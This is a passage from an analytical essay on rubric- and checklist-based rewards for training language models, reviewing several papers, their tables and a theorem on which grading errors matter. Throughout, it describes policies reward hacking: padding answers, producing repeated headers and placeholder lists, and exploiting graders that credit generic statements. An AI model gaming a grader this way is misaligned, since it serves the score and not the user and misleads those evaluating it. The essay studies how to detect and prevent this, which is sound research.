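Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) make the first of these claims in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*. Their method turns each instruction into a checklist, scores an answer on every item with a model grader or a small program, and combines the scores into a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way and compared it with versions trained using reward models or other methods. Only the checklist version improved on all five benchmarks. It gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test instruction-following, and 3 points in win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot questions.

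Language models do most of the judging on those three benchmarks, and the two instruction-following tests check a list of requirements much as the training reward does. The gains are good evidence that checklists teach a policy to do what the user asked, but weaker evidence that they improve qualities the user never mentioned.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues) reports a similar pattern. Its best rubric-trained policy beat a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, compared with up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The science questions are scored with an answer key, and HealthBench answers are scored by a model applying physicians' criteria. Rubrics may help most with open-ended answers, which multiple choice can't measure, or rubric training may mostly teach a policy to score well on rubrics. Neither result compares rubrics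 with a reward model trained on preferences.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison on medical questions in *Chasing the Tail*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several rewards and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished model Qwen's developers built on the same base.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
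| Reward model trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs of strong answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The ordinary rubric did no better than a reward model, so explicit criteria were not enough. The refined rubric did better than both the ordinary rubric and the reward models. The reward models also showed the weakness that defenders of rubrics expect. Adding Gemini's answers to the training data raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to the judge. But these reward models were trained on only 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and other developers have used up to 20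 million examples.

### Why mistakes about the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the success of refinement with a theorem about which grading errors do the most harm. Suppose every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, and the untrained policy produces answers evenly across that range. A grader also gives scores from 0 to 1, spread just as evenly, but may put the answers in the wrong order. Training includes the usual penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the untrained policy. The average true quality of the trained policy's answers is then

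$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of the answers that the grader scores at $u$. The weight $e^{u/\beta}$ rises steeply with the score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, answers from the top tenth of scores make up 63% of what the trained policy writes, and answers from the bottom half make up less than 1%. The distance the policy moves from its starting point depends only on $\beta$, so a bad grader moves it just as far as a good one.

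This table applies the formula to three invented graders. The average quality before training is 0.50, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

| Grader | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

A grader's mistakes in ranking poor answers soon stop mattering, because the policy stops writing those answers. When the grader misranks the best answers, quality rises a little and then falls, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models. Zhang and colleagues find that a grader can misjudge most answers and still train a policy almost perfectly under moderate optimisation, as long as it ranks the top 10% correctly.

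The theorem assumes that the score depends only on quality, so it doesn't cover a grader that scores a padded answer above an equally good concise one. The weight depends on an answer's score, not its quality, so the dangerous errors include giving bad answers top marks as well as failing to distinguish excellent answers from good ones. Comparing strong answers with each other mainly helps with the second kind of error.

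### Criteria from two strong answers

In Zhang and colleagues' method, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the question alone. Other models answer the question, and a grader scores their answers. GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric to tell the two highest-scoring answers apart, and the cycle repeats with the revised rubric.

In the published example, a girl with pain at the inner corner of her eye and a long history of using decongestants develops chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a clot in the cavernous sinus, a channel for blood behind the eyes, and each scores 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 adds criteria about urgent scans and other nerves that the clot may affect, the first answer scores 25 out of 27 and the second scores 22.

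A doctor would probably agree that the scans matter. But the first answer also received 3 points for linking the eye pain and decongestants to a sinus or tear duct infection, and 1 point for mentioning the other nerves, and the version printed in the paper does neither. The paper may have shortened it. If not, a strict grader would put the second answer, which unlike the first explains where the infection came from, ahead by 22 to 21.

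GPT-4.1 is not told which answer is better, so the new criteria reflect its view of which differences matter. Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge the trained policies' answers, so that disagreement between the rubric's writer and the judge could not affect the results. The experiment therefore tests whether a rubric can carry GPT-4.1's preferences into training, not whether those preferences are good.

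Refining the rubrics with four pairs of responses from a pool of 16 strong models raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7% on general questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance. Using one pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, added only about 2 points in either field. In longer medical and financial training runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubrics kept their gains much longer before declining.

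Even so, the refined rubrics were far from separating excellent answers reliably. On pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics gave the higher score to GPT-4.1's preferred answer 40.3% of the time, and the most varied refinement raised this to 47.9%. (Ties counted as failures, so a coin toss is not the right comparison.)

The changes to the medical rubrics also had little to do with formulaic writing. About 12% moved a criterion from superficial to substantive qualities, and pairs from the weaker model prompted such changes slightly more often than pairs from the stronger one. The largest group, almost 17%, required explicit statements or justifications, which a policy can often supply by adding a sentence. The general questions excluded creative writing and anything without an objectively better answer, so these results apply more to advice than to essays.

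Some of the improvement may also be due to length. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the *Chasing the Tail* method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, rose by 12.3 points, but by only 3.0 after a statistical correction for length. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the correction did not change the gain.

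### Criteria from expert writing

The simple defence of rubrics is weakest for academic prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from a well-written paper and asked a model to rewrite it from scratch at about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as both writer and judge. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. With rubrics generated in the usual way by a language model, they scored the model's section higher every time.

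The starting rubrics in their next experiment may explain why. They listed the claims, methods and results a section should convey. A model can restate all of them, producing what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper" inside each section, while a human author leaves out of the introduction what belongs elsewhere. This is the same imbalance between presence and absence criteria, and here it worsened a bias in the judges.

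To repair the rubrics, Li and colleagues had one model, Kimi K2.6, rewrite the instructions that another, Muse Spark 1.1, uses to generate a rubric for each section. After every attempt, Kimi received data on how far the human sections outscored Muse Spark's own and where the rubrics had failed. The researchers instructed it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". The process used only 13 papers, eight for rewriting and five for checking. On the five checking papers, the average score of the human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and that of the model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics also ranked human sections first on separate test papers. They required fewer particular facts and gave more weight to economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

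Those sound like qualities of good writing, but the method would also reward any criterion that happened to identify human authors. Li and colleagues checked this by sorting human papers by quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points in high-quality papers, 0.95 in medium-quality papers and 0.37 in low-quality papers. A rubric that only detected human authorship would have given all three groups about the same lead. The 0.37-point lead in low-quality papers could still come from authorship, and if GPT-5.6 writes better than those authors, the effect of authorship must be larger than 0.37.

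A deeper problem is that nobody asked readers to compare the published sections with the model-written ones. Li and colleagues assume that the published section is better because the paper is good. That is plausible, but it means the reversal depends partly on how they define the better section.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on the new rubrics. After the first round, they optimised a second set of rubrics to expose the model's remaining faults and trained on both sets. They built a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 did the scoring, with human-written sections fixed at a score of 10.

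| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round looks like ordinary reward hacking. The policy overtook human authors on the rubrics it trained on, became much worse on the second set and made no progress on the third. The second round reversed the decline and improved the policy on rubrics it had never trained on, so the improvement did not come only from learning one list.

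But the old preference also returned under the second rubrics. Eight of the ten models Li and colleagues tested, including the untrained Qwen, scored higher than the human sections. Criteria designed to catch one policy's faults can evidently miss the faults of others, and a rubric that once ranked human writing first may not do so when that writing is compared with other models' outputs.

In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. They were expert judges of their own papers, but they also knew which faults they had set out to remove. These small tests compared two versions of Qwen and did not include the human originals.

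One round of training raised the policy's rubric score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2, higher than any other model tested, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. The policy had hardly used semicolons before training, and afterwards it used them about one and a half times as often as the human writers did. Li and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a measure of how closely such features matched the human text. Sentences shortened to 20 words on average and semicolons returned to the human rate, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The rubric therefore gave the same score to quite different prose styles. Matching human averages doesn't make a story good, but it can stop a policy from overusing one literary habit until its writing becomes formulaic.

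Good criteria also need a capable grader. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the optimised rubrics to stories and Wikipedia articles, it still ranked Muse Spark's text above the human text, while three stronger graders did not.

### Repairs during and before training

Other repairs change the rubric during training or test it beforehand. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training by comparing the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises criteria and weights between stages of training and checks whether the answer contains what each criterion requires. Before training starts, Yang and colleagues look for bad answers that get full marks.

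| Repair | Result with the repair | Result without it | What measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring half the criteria at random | 57.4 in science, 30.1 in medicine | 50.4 and 28.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, late in training |
| Adding criteria during training | Up to 8% better | Fixed rubrics | Model judges, rubric scores and multiple-choice questions |
| Revising criteria and checking for evidence | 78.4% correct | 72.4% | Labelled answers to medical research questions |
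| Attacking the rubric beforehand | 77.1% of preferred answers chosen | 70.1% | Benchmark labels |

Although the results are not comparable, we can compare the mechanisms. Dropout works without identifying any fault in the rubric. Suppose two answers each lead the rest by 4 points, one because of a single 4-point criterion and the other because of four 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. This extra variation in the first lead may slow the policy in learning tricks that satisfy only one criterion, though *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

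Late in training on the full rubric, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. With half the criteria ignored at each step, the policy wrote more varied answers and did better on demanding criteria. In science, it met 55.9% of the criteria that required a comparison, up from 41.9%.

But dropout only reduced the decline. In science, the policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 on the full rubric. Dropout's advantage lasted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data. The peak scores were close with and without dropout, so a developer who could afford a strong judge to find the peak might do nearly as well without dropout by stopping there. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped a little more, because otherwise one copy often remains and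 keeps rewarding the same trick. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs.

Fan and Yoon start with a fault in the grader that a better rubric might not fix. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the criterion required, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one example, a criterion required the answer to ask where a patient lived, and the grader gave credit for saying that guidelines differ between regions. These results are strong evidence for the second premise of the charge, at least for cheap graders.

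Fan and Yoon therefore have the grader score each criterion separately on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. They use the lowest of the three scores. They also pair each question with a copy in which one fact differs, such as the patient's age. An answer that would suit both versions loses credit wherever the fact matters, so the pairs test almost directly for formulaic answers.

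The improvement on labelled answers doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but much of it may not come from the rubric. Three newer training algorithms without these changes also beat the ordinary one, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 percentage points on the three models that Fan and Yoon tested. Each result comes from a single run.

Yang and colleagues' method finds rubric flaws that comparisons between strong answers miss. One model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect. The rubric must then change until the answer loses marks. In their simplest example, the rubric requires only the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

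The full method, in which the attacker writes a bad answer, produced rubrics that identified the preferred answer 77.1% of the time. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and 74.0% for *Chasing the Tail*. The number of criteria hardly grew, so longer rubrics don't explain the improvement. In training, Yang and colleagues' rubrics also beat *Chasing the Tail* on every comparison corrected for length or style, though often by only a point or two, and GPT-4.1 was always the judge.

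A length penalty is much cruder. In 2026, OpenAI used length-adjusted HealthBench scores, which deduct points for long answers, so an extra fact raises the score only if it gains more points than its length loses. Such a penalty addresses a real weakness, since Li and colleagues found that in early tests without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the human originals and tended to score higher as a result. But a penalty on characters deducts the same amount for a needless disclaimer as for a necessary warning of the same length. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty, its answers became shorter but also more confident and less accurate.

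### Can any list be enough?

If Sadler is right about preset criteria, all of these repairs have a limit. Applied to model graders, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rubric is a finite list that somebody writes before seeing the answer.
2. An answer can be good in a way that nobody foresaw.
3. A grader that follows the list gives no credit for such merit.
4. An unforeseen good answer can therefore score below a weaker answer that matches the list.

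How often a good answer surprises the rubric's writer depends on the task. A question about a drug's maximum dose has few good answers, and a doctor can list what they must contain. An essay can succeed with an argument that the examiner has never seen. If the published paper sections are as good as Li and colleagues assume, they are a real example of merit that a rubric missed, because they lost marks under the first rubrics for leaving things out.

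The claim that a list gives no credit for unforeseen merit is easier to dispute, because it depends on how the criteria are worded. An unexpected argument about the library's Sunday opening would earn nothing under "mentions staffing costs" but could earn credit under "answers the strongest objection". Narrow criteria are more common. Zhang and colleagues, for example, instruct GPT-4.1 to put the required fact in the criterion itself, and they reject "the response must be accurate" as too vague. This makes criteria easy to check but ties them to the answer their author expected. Li and colleagues' optimised criteria were broader, and weaker graders applied them less well. Broad criteria also leave more to the grader's judgement, so any preferences the grader has can affect the score more.

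The conclusion is also modest. Such mistakes can happen, but they may not be common, and readers without a rubric make them too. The lay reader who complained about long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace had no rubric. The mistake matters more in training, though, because if unexpectedly good answers keep scoring below the others, the policy may stop producing them before anyone notices.

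The strongest reply is that the criteria don't have to be written before the answers. A language model can write new criteria for every prompt, compare the answers and revise the criteria as often as necessary, so no single list has to be complete. The gains from refinement support this reply, as does the second round of Li and colleagues' training, which repaired the damage done by the first.

One of Fan and Yoon's experiments suggests that continuously revising the rubrics may matter more than the final rubrics themselves. They trained a new policy using only the final version, and its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 8.8 to 9.0. Training with continuous revision had reached 13.0, and ordinary training on the original rubrics had reached 10.6. Each was run only once, so the exact figures mean little, but training on the final rubrics alone clearly lost most of the method's benefit.

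Revising a rubric still requires a judgement from outside it. *Chasing the Tail* takes this from GPT-4.1's view of two answers, *Rubric Armor* from a model that confirms the defect, and *Aligning Autoresearch* from the decision to treat published writing as better. If that judge also prefers formulaic text, each revision can add the preference to the criteria. A judge with better taste can improve the rubric, but only after the rubric has produced a wrong score. For example, a revised library rubric could reward the argument about the Tuesday morning shift only once a reader had preferred that essay despite its score of 2 out of 4.
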